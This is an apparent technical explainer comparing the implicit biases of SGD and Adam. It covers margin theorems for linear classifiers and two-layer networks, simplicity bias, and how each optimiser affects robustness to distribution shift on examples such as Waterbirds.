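# Simplicity Bias in SGD and Adam, and How the Choice of Optimiser Affects Robustness to Distribution Shift

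## The optimisers, the kinds of simplicity, and the claim about distribution shift

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to rely on simple patterns in their training data, even where more complex patterns predict the labels as well or better. Researchers have studied it mostly in networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), one of the two common training methods. The bias matters most under distribution shift, when the data a network is used on differs from its training data, because a simple pattern that held in training may not hold in the new data. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, argue that networks trained with Adam, the other common method, are less prone to simplicity bias and perform better under certain shifts. Other experiments favour SGD. Part of the disagreement arises because researchers use "simple" in more than one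 sense.

The running example is Waterbirds, an image dataset in which a network has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network can therefore classify nearly all of the training images correctly from the background alone.

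### How the optimisers move the weights

A network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The loss measures how far its predictions are from the correct labels, and the gradient lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases. An optimiser is the rule that uses the gradient to change the weights.

Gradient descent (GD) steps directly against the gradient. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $g_t$ for the gradient at step $t$ and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small positive number, the rule is

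$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, g_t .$$

GD computes $g_t$ on the whole training set. SGD computes it on a small random batch, which takes less computation but gives a noisier estimate. Many proofs concern gradient flow, the limit of GD with infinitely small steps, because it is often easier to analyse (Vardi, 2022, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*).

Momentum adds a memory of past gradients. In the form that Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) use in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, the optimiser keeps a running sum and steps against that instead:

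$$G_t = \mu\, G_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, G_t .$$

A typical value of $\mu$ is 0.9. Momentum smooths the optimisation path, but all weights still share one learning rate, so SGD counts as a non-adaptive optimiser with or without momentum.

Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

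$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2 .$$

Both averages start at zero and so come out too small in the first steps. Adam corrects for this and then divides one by the root of the other:

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} .$$

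Adam performs all of these operations separately for each weight. The default settings are a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.001, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, which only prevents division by zero. Optimisers that rescale each weight's step separately are called adaptive. RMSProp, an older adaptive optimiser, is similar to Adam but lacks the correction for averages that start at zero.

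SignGD is the bare version of the same idea. It discards the size of each entry of the gradient and keeps the sign:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, \mathrm{sign}(g_t) .$$

Adam's first step is exactly a signGD step if $\epsilon$ is zero. At $t=1$ the average $m_1$ equals $(1-\beta_1) g_1$, and bias correction divides it by $1-\beta_1$, so $\hat m_1 = g_1$. Similarly, $\hat v_1 = g_1^2$, so the ratio $\hat m_1/\sqrt{\hat v_1}$ is $g_1/|g_1|$, the sign of $g_1$. Vasudeva and colleagues point this out, and add that with $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 0$ Adam coincides with signGD at every step. Theorists therefore often prove a result for signGD and read it as a result about Adam.

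A worked step shows how far apart the rules are. Suppose a model has two weights and the gradient is (10, 0.1).

- SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the weights by (−0.1, −0.001). The first weight moves a hundred times as far as the second.
- Adam at its default settings computes $m_1 = (1, 0.01)$ and $v_1 = (0.1, 0.00001)$. After correction these become (10, 0.1) and (100, 0.01). The root of the latter is (10, 0.1), so the ratio is (1, 1) and both weights change by −0.001.

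Adam resembles signGD less when the gradients vary from step to step. If the second gradient is (10, −0.1), so that the small entry has changed sign, signGD again moves both weights by a full step, the second now in the opposite direction. Adam's corrected averages are about (10, −0.0053) and (100, 0.01), and the ratio is about (1, −0.053), so Adam moves the first weight by a full step and the second by about a twentieth of one. Kingma and Ba call this ratio a signal-to-noise ratio. It is small for a weight whose gradient keeps changing sign, so that weight hardly moves. They also note that multiplying every gradient by a constant leaves Adam's steps unchanged, whereas it multiplies SGD's steps by that constant. So when a property of the data produces small but consistent gradients, SGD takes small steps and Adam takes nearly full ones.

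### Why several solutions fit the same data

The loss alone rarely determines which network training produces. A network with more weights than training examples is similar to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has infinitely many solutions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. For tasks involving images, medical records and text, D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The networks performed similarly on ordinary test data but differently on tests built to probe particular weaknesses.

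The optimiser helps fill this gap. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. It is called implicit because it is not written into the loss, unlike an explicit penalty on large weights. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) stresses that the bias it describes is specific to gradient descent and changes with a method such as Adam. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) reports that even changing the settings of the same algorithm can alter the bias.

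Suppose a linear model predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with both weights starting at zero, and trains on a single example with input (10, 0.1) and target −1. Under half the squared error, the first gradient is (10, 0.1), as in the worked step. Every later gradient is a multiple of the first, so GD moves along a single line and stops near (−0.1, −0.001). SignGD moves both weights by the same amount and stops near (−0.099, −0.099). Adam also moves them equally, because the two weights' gradients keep the same ratio throughout training and Adam's division by gradient size cancels it. All three optimisers fit the training example.

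If the correct answer stays at −1, which solution is more accurate depends on how the input changes. On (0, 10), where the first property is absent and the second is strong, GD's solution predicts −0.01 and signGD's predicts −0.99, so signGD's is more accurate. On (10, −10), where the second property has reversed sign, GD's solution predicts −0.99 and signGD's predicts 0, so GD's is more accurate. We can't tell from the training example which of these inputs will come next.

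### Two meanings of simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is an implicit bias towards simple solutions. Papers use the term for two different things, often without saying which.

One kind of simplicity is a property of the finished network, which computes a simple function. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines this using the decision boundary, the surface that separates the inputs a network assigns to each of two classes. It ranks a feature by the smallest number of straight pieces the boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. In the paper's example, a network can tell white swans from bears by colour, which needs only a roughly linear rule but fails on polar bears, or by shape, which needs a more complicated rule but almost never fails. A network with simplicity bias in this sense ends up with the colour rule, however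 long it trains.

The other kind of simplicity bias concerns the order of learning during training, in which the network picks up simple patterns before complex ones. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) describes a first phase in which an SGD-trained network learns almost the best possible linear classifier, before anything more complex contributes much. In their survey of earlier work in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) distinguish the two kinds as simplicity bias "of features" and "of training dynamics".

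Neither implies the other. A network can learn simple patterns first and still end up with a complicated function, if training continues and the simple patterns leave enough errors to correct. In the bird example, it might learn the background first and the shape of the beak later. Whether it learns the beak depends on how much loss remains after it has learned the background.

The converse also fails. A deep linear network, which stacks several layers without nonlinearities between them, can compute only linear functions, whatever the optimiser. Two optimisers can still reach the same function while learning the components of the data in different orders. Dragutinović and colleagues compare gradient flow from small weights, which learns the components one at a time, strongest first, with a simplified form of Muon, which learns them all at once. Muon is a recent optimiser that gives all directions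 of a weight matrix's update equal size.

Longer training does not reliably increase complexity either. Tsoy and Konstantinov show that when only the combination of two properties predicts the label, the network's reliance on a few features grows late in training. Their proof of this result depends on an assumption about a four-neuron network, which they checked by experiment.

"Simple" is also ambiguous. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several notions of simplicity that are not equivalent, including functions made of low frequencies, which change slowly as the input changes, and functions with little overall variation. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) looks at the data instead, and finds that networks take higher-order statistics of the inputs into account only as training progresses. A single feature can be simple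 by one measure and not by another. For example, a faint pixel whose position gives away the label needs only a linear rule, so it is simple by the standard of Shah and colleagues. But when Dragutinović and colleagues added such a pixel to images of handwritten digits, SGD relied on the digit first as long as the pixel was dim. The order depended on the strength of the features, which is distinct from the shape of the boundary.

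### Core features, spurious features and kinds of shift

A core feature is a property of the input that predicts the label both in training and after the shift. A spurious feature, or shortcut, predicts the label only in training. In Waterbirds, the bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. The distinction depends on the shift as much as on the image. If all future photos show birds in their usual habitats, the background remains a good predictor of the label.

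Three kinds of shift recur in the experiments. A flipped correlation reverses the link between the spurious feature and the label, for example by showing every waterbird in the test set on land. Vasudeva and colleagues use a test of this sort with coloured patches on digits. A change in group proportions keeps the same kinds of image but changes how common each one is, as in the Waterbirds test set, where each type of bird is split equally between the two backgrounds. A new domain adds something absent from training, such as birds over city streets.

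The benchmark *WILDS* (2020), which contains ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, covers the last two under the names "subpopulation shift" and "domain generalization". *Change is Hard* (2023) divides subpopulation shift into spurious correlations, imbalance among labels, imbalance among other attributes, and attributes missing from the training data. It notes that real datasets often mix several of these. Good results for an optimiser on one kind of shift are therefore not evidence that it will do well on the others.

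The table gives the accuracy of a classifier that looks only at the background, after training on Waterbirds.

| Test images | Birds on their usual background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn like the training data | 95% | 95% |
| Changed group proportions | 50% | 50% |
| Flipped correlation | 0% | 0% |
| New domain (city streets) | none | training does not settle it |

This classifier has high in-distribution accuracy, which is measured on data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Researchers therefore also report out-of-distribution accuracy, measured on data from a different distribution, and worst-group accuracy. For Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among four groups of test images (each type of bird on each background). The background-only classifier's worst-group accuracy is zero, whatever the proportions of the four groups. Real networks score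 above zero, but below their average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network using SGD with momentum until it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

Worst-group accuracy may be low because the network never learned to recognise the birds, or because it recognises them but gives the background more weight in its final decision. Decoded accuracy helps to distinguish these cases. To obtain it, the experimenter freezes everything except the last layer, retrains that layer on data in which the groups are balanced, and measures accuracy again, usually in the worst group. If accuracy rises sharply, the network already contained the information about the bird. The measure is generous because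 the last layer is retrained on data in which the background does not help to predict the label, which was not true of the original training data.

### The claim as a chain

The case for Adam runs through five steps.

1. SGD favours simple features.
2. Spurious features are often the simple ones.
3. So networks trained with SGD lean on spurious features and fail when the data shift.
4. Adam learns a wider range of features.
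5. So networks trained with Adam are more robust.

Each step can be false even if the others are true. For example, SGD's bias towards simple features may appear in the order of learning but not in the finished network, or at one learning rate but not at another.

The idea that spurious features are simple is an empirical guess, which Shah and colleagues present as a hypothesis. It is plausible for a blue lake behind a duck but less so for the dim pixel. When the spurious feature is the weaker or more complex one, SGD's bias is an advantage because it steers the network away from that feature, at least for a while.

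SGD is not automatically fragile either, because a network may learn the simple feature and then the core feature as well. In other cases the problem is in the data, and a different optimiser should help little. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may have carried information from the doctor's examination that the rest of the image lacked. If so, the best possible predictor on the training data would use them, and any optimiser that came close to that predictor would produce a network that used them too.

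Adam may not learn a wider range of features than SGD. Shah and colleagues report that extreme reliance on the simplest feature persisted across several optimisers in their experiments, and a result proved for signGD may not hold for Adam with its moving averages switched on. A wider range of features can also include more spurious ones, because an optimiser that takes nearly full steps on weak signals will do the same for a weak shortcut. Even a network that has learned the core feature may not use it in its predictions, which shows up as a gap between decoded and worst-group accuracy.

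Vasudeva and colleagues claim that Adam is more robust than SGD when simplicity bias is harmful, and they chose settings where it is. In an early footnote, they write that they aim to contrast the two biases without advocating either optimiser in general. They also accept in their appendix that richer or simpler features may be preferable depending on the problem. A dataset with a complex shortcut and a simple core feature is therefore consistent with their claim, but it does refute the unconditional claim that Adam is more robust than SGD.

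## Proofs about linear classifiers: which margin each optimiser maximises

Theorists understand SGD and Adam best on linear classifiers, which multiply each input feature by a weight and predict the label from the sign of the sum. The decision boundary is flat with either optimiser, so neither can learn a more complex function than the other. But the two optimisers divide the weight among the features differently, which matters when a feature stops predicting the label.

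Write the labels as $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and call $w\cdot x$ the score of the input $x$. A dataset is linearly separable if some weights give every training example a score with the correct sign. Usually many weights do, and the margin ranks them:

$$\gamma(w)=\min_i \frac{y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)}{\|w\|}.$$

The norm $\|w\|$ measures the size of the weights. Dividing by it ensures that doubling all the weights doesn't increase the margin. How classifiers rank by margin depends on the norm. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute weight. The L2 margin is the ordinary distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. The L∞ margin is also a distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, but it is measured by adding up the absolute changes in each feature.

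### Gradient descent and the L2 margin

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* proves that GD tends to the classifier with the largest L2 margin. The theorem holds for any linearly separable dataset, any starting point and any fixed learning rate below a limit that depends on the data. The loss must have an exponential tail, as the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-u})$ does, where $u$ is the score times the label. Such a loss never quite reaches zero, so the weights keep growing for as long as training continues. After $t$ steps they are

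$$w(t)=\hat w\,\log t+\rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ points in the direction with the largest L2 margin and the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows no faster than $\log\log t$. The direction of $w(t)$ therefore approaches that of $\hat w$.

This happens because a training example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its score improves. An example with $u=10$ contributes about 150 times less than one with $u=5$. As the scores grow, almost all of the gradient comes from the examples nearest the boundary, so GD's weights become mostly a weighted sum of those examples. The classifier with the largest L2 margin is also a weighted sum of those examples.

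After $t$ steps of GD, the loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, but the error in the direction falls only as $1/\log t$ on almost all datasets. To halve that error, GD has to square the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. A classifier can therefore have a tiny training loss and still be far from the theorem's limit. Momentum and small random batches did not change the limit in the paper's experiments, and later proofs confirmed this.

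### Adam and the L∞ margin

SignGD maximises the L∞ margin instead. Let $S$ be the sum of the learning rates so far. Each step moves every weight by at most the learning rate $\eta$, so if the weights start at zero, none can exceed $S$ in absolute value. Let $\gamma_\infty$ be the largest L∞ margin that any classifier achieves on the data. With the exponential loss $e^{-u}$ and small steps, each step multiplies the loss by roughly $e^{-\eta\gamma_\infty}$ or less, so after many steps the loss is at most about $e^{-\gamma_\infty S}$. A loss this small requires every example to have a score of at least about $\gamma_\infty S$ on the correct side. Dividing this score by the largest absolute weight, which is at most $S$, gives a margin of about $\gamma_\infty$, which is the largest possible.

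Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, carry this argument over to Adam. The main difficulty is that Adam's ratio $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$ can exceed 1 at some steps, so they have to bound the total movement of each weight over many steps. Their theorem assumes that:

- the data are linearly separable and the loss is logistic or exponential;
- every step uses the whole training set;
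- $\epsilon$ is zero, $\beta_1\le\beta_2$, and no entry of the first gradient is zero;
- the learning rate falls to zero, but slowly enough that $S$ grows without limit, as it does for $1/\sqrt t$.

Under these conditions Adam's L∞ margin converges to the largest possible value. If only one direction achieves that value, the weights converge to that direction. The convergence is also faster than GD's. With a learning rate of $1/\sqrt t$, the gap between the margin and its maximum shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/4}$, up to a constant.

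To check the theorem, Zhang and colleagues generated ten datasets of 50 random points with random labels, and kept the one on which the L2 and L∞ directions differed most. After a million steps, GD, with or without momentum, had approached the largest L2 margin but not the largest L∞ margin. Adam did the reverse, with $\epsilon=0$ and with the default $10^{-8}$. The optimisers therefore found different classifiers, but the experiment cannot show which one generalises better, because random labels contain no pattern that would carry over to new data.

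### An illustration with five features

A made-up dataset shows what the two margins mean for robustness. It has two training examples, $x=(3,1,1,1,1)$ with label +1 and $-x$ with label −1. The first feature is strong, the other four are weak, and all five predict the label.

As in the earlier example with two weights, GD moves each weight in proportion to its feature, while signGD and Adam with $\epsilon=0$ move all the weights equally. GD's direction, $(3,1,1,1,1)$, has the largest L2 margin, and the direction signGD and Adam share, $(1,1,1,1,1)$, has the largest L∞ margin. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) proves that, for squared error on a single training example, signGD with a shrinking learning rate reaches weights of equal size, here $(1,1,1,1,1)/7$.

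The table gives the scores of both classifiers when some features reverse their sign and the true label stays at +1.

| Input | GD: weights (3, 1, 1, 1, 1) | Adam: weights (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Training example (3, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 13 | 7 |
| Strong feature reversed (−3, 1, 1, 1, 1) | −5 | 1 |
| Weak features reversed (3, −1, −1, −1, −1) | 5 | −1 |

Only Adam's classifier is still right if the strong feature is the shortcut and reverses after the shift, and only GD's is still right if the four weak features are the shortcuts instead.

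Reversing features leaves a prediction unchanged if they supplied less than half of the original score. GD gives each feature a weight proportional to its size, so the feature contributes the square of its size to the score. The strong feature supplies 9 of the 13 points in GD's classifier, but only 3 of the 7 in Adam's. With two weak features instead of four, both classifiers would fail when the strong feature reversed. Neither would fail with ten, so the choice of optimiser affects the outcome only for numbers in between.

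A large margin provides some protection, because a classifier keeps its prediction on a training point under any change smaller than its margin, measured in the dual norm. Reversing the strong feature changes the input by 6 in L1 norm, which is less than the L∞ margin of 7, so Adam's classifier is guaranteed to survive. Reversing the weak features changes the input by 8, so the margin gives no such guarantee. GD's classifier has an L2 margin of only about 3.6, and the two reversals have L2 norms of 6 and 4. Its margin therefore guarantees nothing for either reversal, yet it survives one of them. We cannot rank the optimisers by robustness from their margins alone.

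### A dataset on which the adaptive optimisers fail

Equal weights can be harmful even without a distribution shift. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, constructed a linearly separable dataset in which each example has:

- one feature that equals the label;
- two features that always equal 1;
- some features that equal 1 in this example and 0 in all others: one such feature if the label is +1, and five if it is −1.

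Labels of +1 are slightly more common than labels of −1. The feature that equals the label classifies every example perfectly on its own. The features unique to one training example are always zero on new data, so they are useless there.

Wilson and colleagues train with squared error, starting from zero weights. They prove that Adam, RMSProp and AdaGrad (an older adaptive optimiser) all reach weights of equal size, here 0.25. The first three weights are positive, and the weight on each unique feature has the sign of its example's label. A positive training example scores 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 1, and a negative one scores 0.25 × (−1 + 2 − 5) = −1, so the fit is perfect. On new data the unique features no longer contribute. A positive example scores 0.75 and a negative one scores 0.25, so the classifier labels everything as positive and is wrong on nearly half of new examples if the labels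 are nearly balanced.

GD and SGD make no errors on new data. With 60 positive and 40 negative training examples, for instance, their solution puts a weight of about 0.97 on the feature that equals the label and about 0.01 on each constant feature. New positive examples then score about 0.99, and new negative ones about −0.94. All 100 training examples push the weight of the feature that equals the label in the same direction, while only one example affects the weight of each unique feature. GD's weights reflect this difference, but adaptive optimisers remove it by dividing by gradient size.

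The failure also occurs under the logistic loss. On this dataset, the equal-weight solution has the largest L∞ margin and GD's solution has the largest L2 margin, so the margin theorems lead to the same two classifiers as under squared error.

Wilson and colleagues designed the example to be extreme, and it concerns new data from the same distribution. It is still evidence against the general idea that using more features makes a classifier more reliable, because most of the extra features here only identify individual training examples. Wilson and colleagues call the adaptive solution "far simpler" than GD's because all its weights have the same size, whereas Vasudeva and colleagues describe Adam's solutions as the richer ones.

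### Where the result for Adam holds

In practice Adam runs with a positive $\epsilon$, on small batches, in deep networks and with various learning-rate schedules. Each of these can change which margin it maximises.

The constant $\epsilon$ matters because gradients shrink towards zero on separable data and eventually become much smaller than $\epsilon$. It then dominates the denominator, and Adam's step becomes proportional to the gradient. Earlier work had proved that Adam with a positive $\epsilon$ ends at the largest L2 margin, like GD. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, reconcile this with the L∞ result by working out when each applies. For a small $\epsilon$, Adam first comes close to the largest L∞ margin. Its steps then start to resemble GD's, but by then the weights are large and the steps are tiny, so the direction of the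 weights hardly changes for a long time. If the learning rate falls as $1/\sqrt t$, the steps start to resemble GD's after a time that grows as the square of $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Getting close to the largest L2 margin takes far longer, a time that grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$.

Fan and Szepesvári tested this on eight datasets of 64 points each. At the smallest $\epsilon$ they tried, $10^{-11}$, more than 83% of the gap to the largest L2 margin remained after Adam's steps had become similar to GD's. The L∞ result is therefore more relevant to training of ordinary length, at least on full batches. They also note that the late move towards the L2 margin can improve or worsen predictions on new data, depending on the data.

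Adam can lose its L∞ bias when batches are small. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) proves that Adam with one example per step converges to the largest L2 margin on some datasets. On others, it maximises a margin that depends on the data. Signum, which is signGD with momentum, keeps its L∞ bias at any batch size, so this result for a sign-based method does not carry over to Adam.

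Two further results extend the L∞ bias under the usual conditions. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) proved it for problems with more than two classes. They also showed that Muon maximises a margin based on the spectral norm, which measures how much a weight matrix can stretch an input. Xie and Li (2024) studied AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They showed that if AdamW converges, it reaches a point satisfying the first-order conditions for minimising the loss under a cap on the largest weight. The cap arises because an Adam step moves a weight by at most about the learning rate, while the shrinkage grows with the weight, so beyond some size the shrinkage exceeds the step.

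*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the margin results to some deep networks. A network is homogeneous of degree $L$ if multiplying all its weights by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$. For a network of linear or ReLU layers without bias terms, $L$ is the number of layers (ReLU, the most common nonlinearity, replaces negative values with zero). Gronich and Vardi prove that if the direction of the weights converges, Adam converges to a stationary point of the L∞ margin problem, meaning one that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin but may not achieve it. The proof requires $\epsilon=0$, a learning rate that falls faster than $t^{1/L-1}$, and a network whose output varies smoothly with its weights. ReLU networks do not meet the smoothness condition, and the extra assumption that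 would cover them appeared to fail in the paper's experiments on handwritten digits. The sign-based optimisers in those experiments, Adam and Signum, still reached the largest L∞ margins on both ReLU and smooth networks.

The condition on the learning rate turns out to be important. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, consider learning rates proportional to $t^\alpha$ and find three cases:

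- If $\alpha$ is below $1/L-1$, Adam has the L∞ bias on smooth networks.
- If $\alpha$ is between $1/L-1$ and $1/L-1/2$, it has the L∞ bias provided that the direction of the gradient settles down and no entry vanishes relative to the rest.
- If $\alpha$ is above $1/L-1/2$, there is no fixed margin that Adam maximises in every run. This case includes a constant learning rate in any network with more than two layers.

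The third case arises because Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients, in which each past gradient's contribution shrinks by a factor $\beta_2$ at each step. When the learning rate stays high, the gradients shrink so quickly that recent ones add almost nothing to this average. Early gradients then dominate it, and although the average keeps shrinking, its relative sizes for different weights no longer change. From then on Adam behaves like GD with momentum and a separate, fixed scaling for each weight. It maximises an L2 margin whose weighting depends on the early gradients, so two runs from different starting points can end at different classifiers.

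For three-layer ReLU networks, the thresholds are about −0.67 and −0.17. When such networks were trained on 1,024 images of digits, the learning-rate schedule $t^{-0.7}$ produced the largest L∞ margin. A constant rate and $t^{-0.1}$ produced small margins that shrank during training. The order was the same with the default $\epsilon$. Constant and slowly falling learning rates are common in practice, so we cannot assume that Adam maximises the L∞ margin in a deep network.

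### Why the margin does not settle the shape of the boundary

Vasudeva and colleagues claim that GD learns a linear boundary where Adam learns a nonlinear one. The margin theorems for networks do not settle this claim, because they concern the size of the weights rather than the function the weights compute. Vasudeva and colleagues point out that the margin problem may have several stationary points, and that the theorems do not connect these points to the features a network learns. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* similarly notes, for GD, that a nonlinear network can have many different solutions with the same largest margin.

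A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the training data are two positive examples at (1, 2) and (1, −2) and a negative one at (−1, 0). The network has four ReLU neurons, each of which outputs $w\cdot x$ if that is positive and zero otherwise. It adds the outputs of two neurons and subtracts those of the other two. The subtracted neurons both have weights (−0.5, 0), and we compare two choices of weights for the added ones.

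- If both have weights (0.5, 0), the network computes exactly $x_1$. Its boundary is the straight line $x_1=0$.
- If they have weights (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), the boundary is bent and follows $x_1=-|x_2|/3$.

Both networks classify the training data correctly, with a smallest score of 1 on the correct side and a largest weight of 0.5, so they have the same L∞ margin. No network of this form has a larger margin, because the two subtracted neurons must together bring the score at (−1, 0) down to −1, which requires a weight of at least 0.5. A theorem that Adam reaches the largest L∞ margin would be consistent with either boundary.

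The L2 margin does not determine which boundary GD reaches either. Changing the added neurons to (0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, −0.4) leaves the bent boundary where it was and gives that network a slightly larger L2 margin than the straight one. But the straight network is a local optimum, since no small change to its weights increases the L2 margin, and the theorems for GD on homogeneous networks guarantee only convergence to a stationary point. The boundary GD reaches depends on how the neurons move from their starting positions, which Vasudeva and colleagues analyse for data drawn from Gaussian clusters.

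## Proofs about a two-layer network: why gradient descent stays linear and Adam does not

Vasudeva and colleagues chose a dataset and a loss for which the average gradient has an exact formula, so that they could follow how individual neurons move. The formula shows why GD ends with a straight boundary and signGD with a bent one. We can also use it to check when the bent boundary is better, which is less often than the theorems suggest.

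### The data and the network

Each input has two features. Inputs labelled −1 come from one Gaussian cluster, a cloud of points scattered around a centre by normally distributed noise. Inputs labelled +1 come equally often from two clusters further to the right, one above the first axis and one below it. If the noise has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in both features, the centres are

$$m_0=\left(-\tfrac{\mu}{2}\left(\omega+\tfrac1\omega\right),\,0\right),\qquad m_\pm=\left(\tfrac{\mu}{2}\left(\omega-\tfrac1\omega\right),\,\pm\mu\right).$$

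Here $\mu$ is the height of the upper cluster, and a larger $\omega$ moves the two classes further apart horizontally. With $\mu=0.3$ and $\omega=2$, the negative centre is at (−0.375, 0) and the positive ones are at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). All three centres are 0.375 from the origin, so the best boundary passes through the origin. The network's boundary must pass through the origin because the network has no bias terms.

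The Bayes rule is the classifier with the lowest possible error on a distribution. On this one it predicts +1 when

$$\omega x_1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}\log\cosh\frac{\mu x_2}{\sigma^2}>0 .$$

When the noise is small, the second term is close to $|x_2|$, so the boundary is roughly a V lying on its side, $\omega x_1+|x_2|=0$. The first feature predicts the label with a linear boundary, while the second predicts it only through its absolute value, which makes the second feature more complex by the standard of Shah and colleagues.

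The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons:

$$f(x)=\sum_k a_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k\cdot x).$$

Each outer weight $a_k$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and stays fixed during training, which changes only the inner weights $w_k$. A neuron is positive if its outer weight is +1 and negative if it is −1.

### What pushes a neuron

The theorems use the linear loss $-y f(x)$, averaged over the whole distribution. The derivative of this loss with respect to $f(x)$ has the same size whether or not the network already classifies the example correctly. A neuron is active only on inputs with $w\cdot x>0$. GD moves a positive neuron towards the positive inputs that activate it and away from the negative ones. It moves a negative neuron the other way.

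Write $\bar w$ for the neuron's direction (its weights divided by their length), and $\Phi$ and $\phi$ for the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. In the formula of Vasudeva and colleagues, GD moves the neuron along

$$-\nabla_w L=\frac a4\Big[\Phi_+m_++\Phi_-m_--2\Phi_0m_0+\sigma(\phi_++\phi_--2\phi_0)\,\bar w\Big],$$

where $\Phi_i=\Phi(m_i\cdot\bar w/\sigma)$ is the fraction of cluster $i$ that activates the neuron and $\phi_i$ is the density at the same point. The last term is there because the inputs that activate a neuron lie, on average, further along its direction than the centre of their cluster. The push depends on the neuron's direction but not on its length, and neurons do not affect each other.

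The table applies the formula to a positive neuron, with $\mu=0.3$, $\omega=2$ and $\sigma=0.2$. Angles are measured from the first axis, and the results below the axis mirror those above it.

| Direction of the neuron | Direction of GD's step | Direction of signGD's step |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 27° | 45° |
| 45° | 26° | 45° |
| 20° | 11° | 45° |
| 10° | 5° | 45° |

GD's step always points closer to the first axis than the neuron does, because both positive clusters activate the neuron to some extent and their vertical pulls partly cancel. SignGD makes the small vertical pull that remains as large as the horizontal one.

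### Gradient descent turns every neuron to the first axis

Theorem 1 covers gradient flow, which is GD with infinitely small steps. It assumes that both features have equal noise, that $\omega\ge2$, and that $\mu/\sigma\ge0.8$. The direction of every positive neuron then tends to (1, 0) and that of every negative neuron to (−1, 0). As a result, the network computes the rule $\mathrm{sign}(x_1)$, which does not depend on the second feature.

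The proof tracks the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between a positive neuron and the first axis. The cosine rises at least as fast as a constant times $\sin^2\theta/\|w\|$, and the length $\|w\|$ grows at most linearly in time. If the angle stayed away from zero, the cosine would grow at least as fast as $\log t$ and eventually exceed 1, which is impossible.

The turn is slow. With the table's settings, the formula implies that a small angle shrinks roughly as $t^{-0.47}$, so training must run a little over four times as long to halve it. The neuron's second weight keeps growing, but more slowly than the first, so a network trained for a finite time keeps a slight bend.

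### SignGD sends the positive neurons to the diagonals

Theorem 2 describes signGD on the same data, for $0.8\le\mu/\sigma\le1.5$ and initial weights shorter than half a step:

- A positive neuron that starts above the first axis ends up along (1, 1).
- A positive neuron that starts below it ends up along (1, −1).
- A negative neuron ends up along (−1, 0).

Positive and negative neurons behave differently because the vertical push has opposite signs for them. It drives a positive neuron further from the first axis, on whichever side the neuron started. It drives a negative neuron back towards the axis, but signGD always takes a full step, so the neuron overshoots and returns at the next step. The negative neuron's second weight therefore keeps switching sign while its first weight grows steadily.

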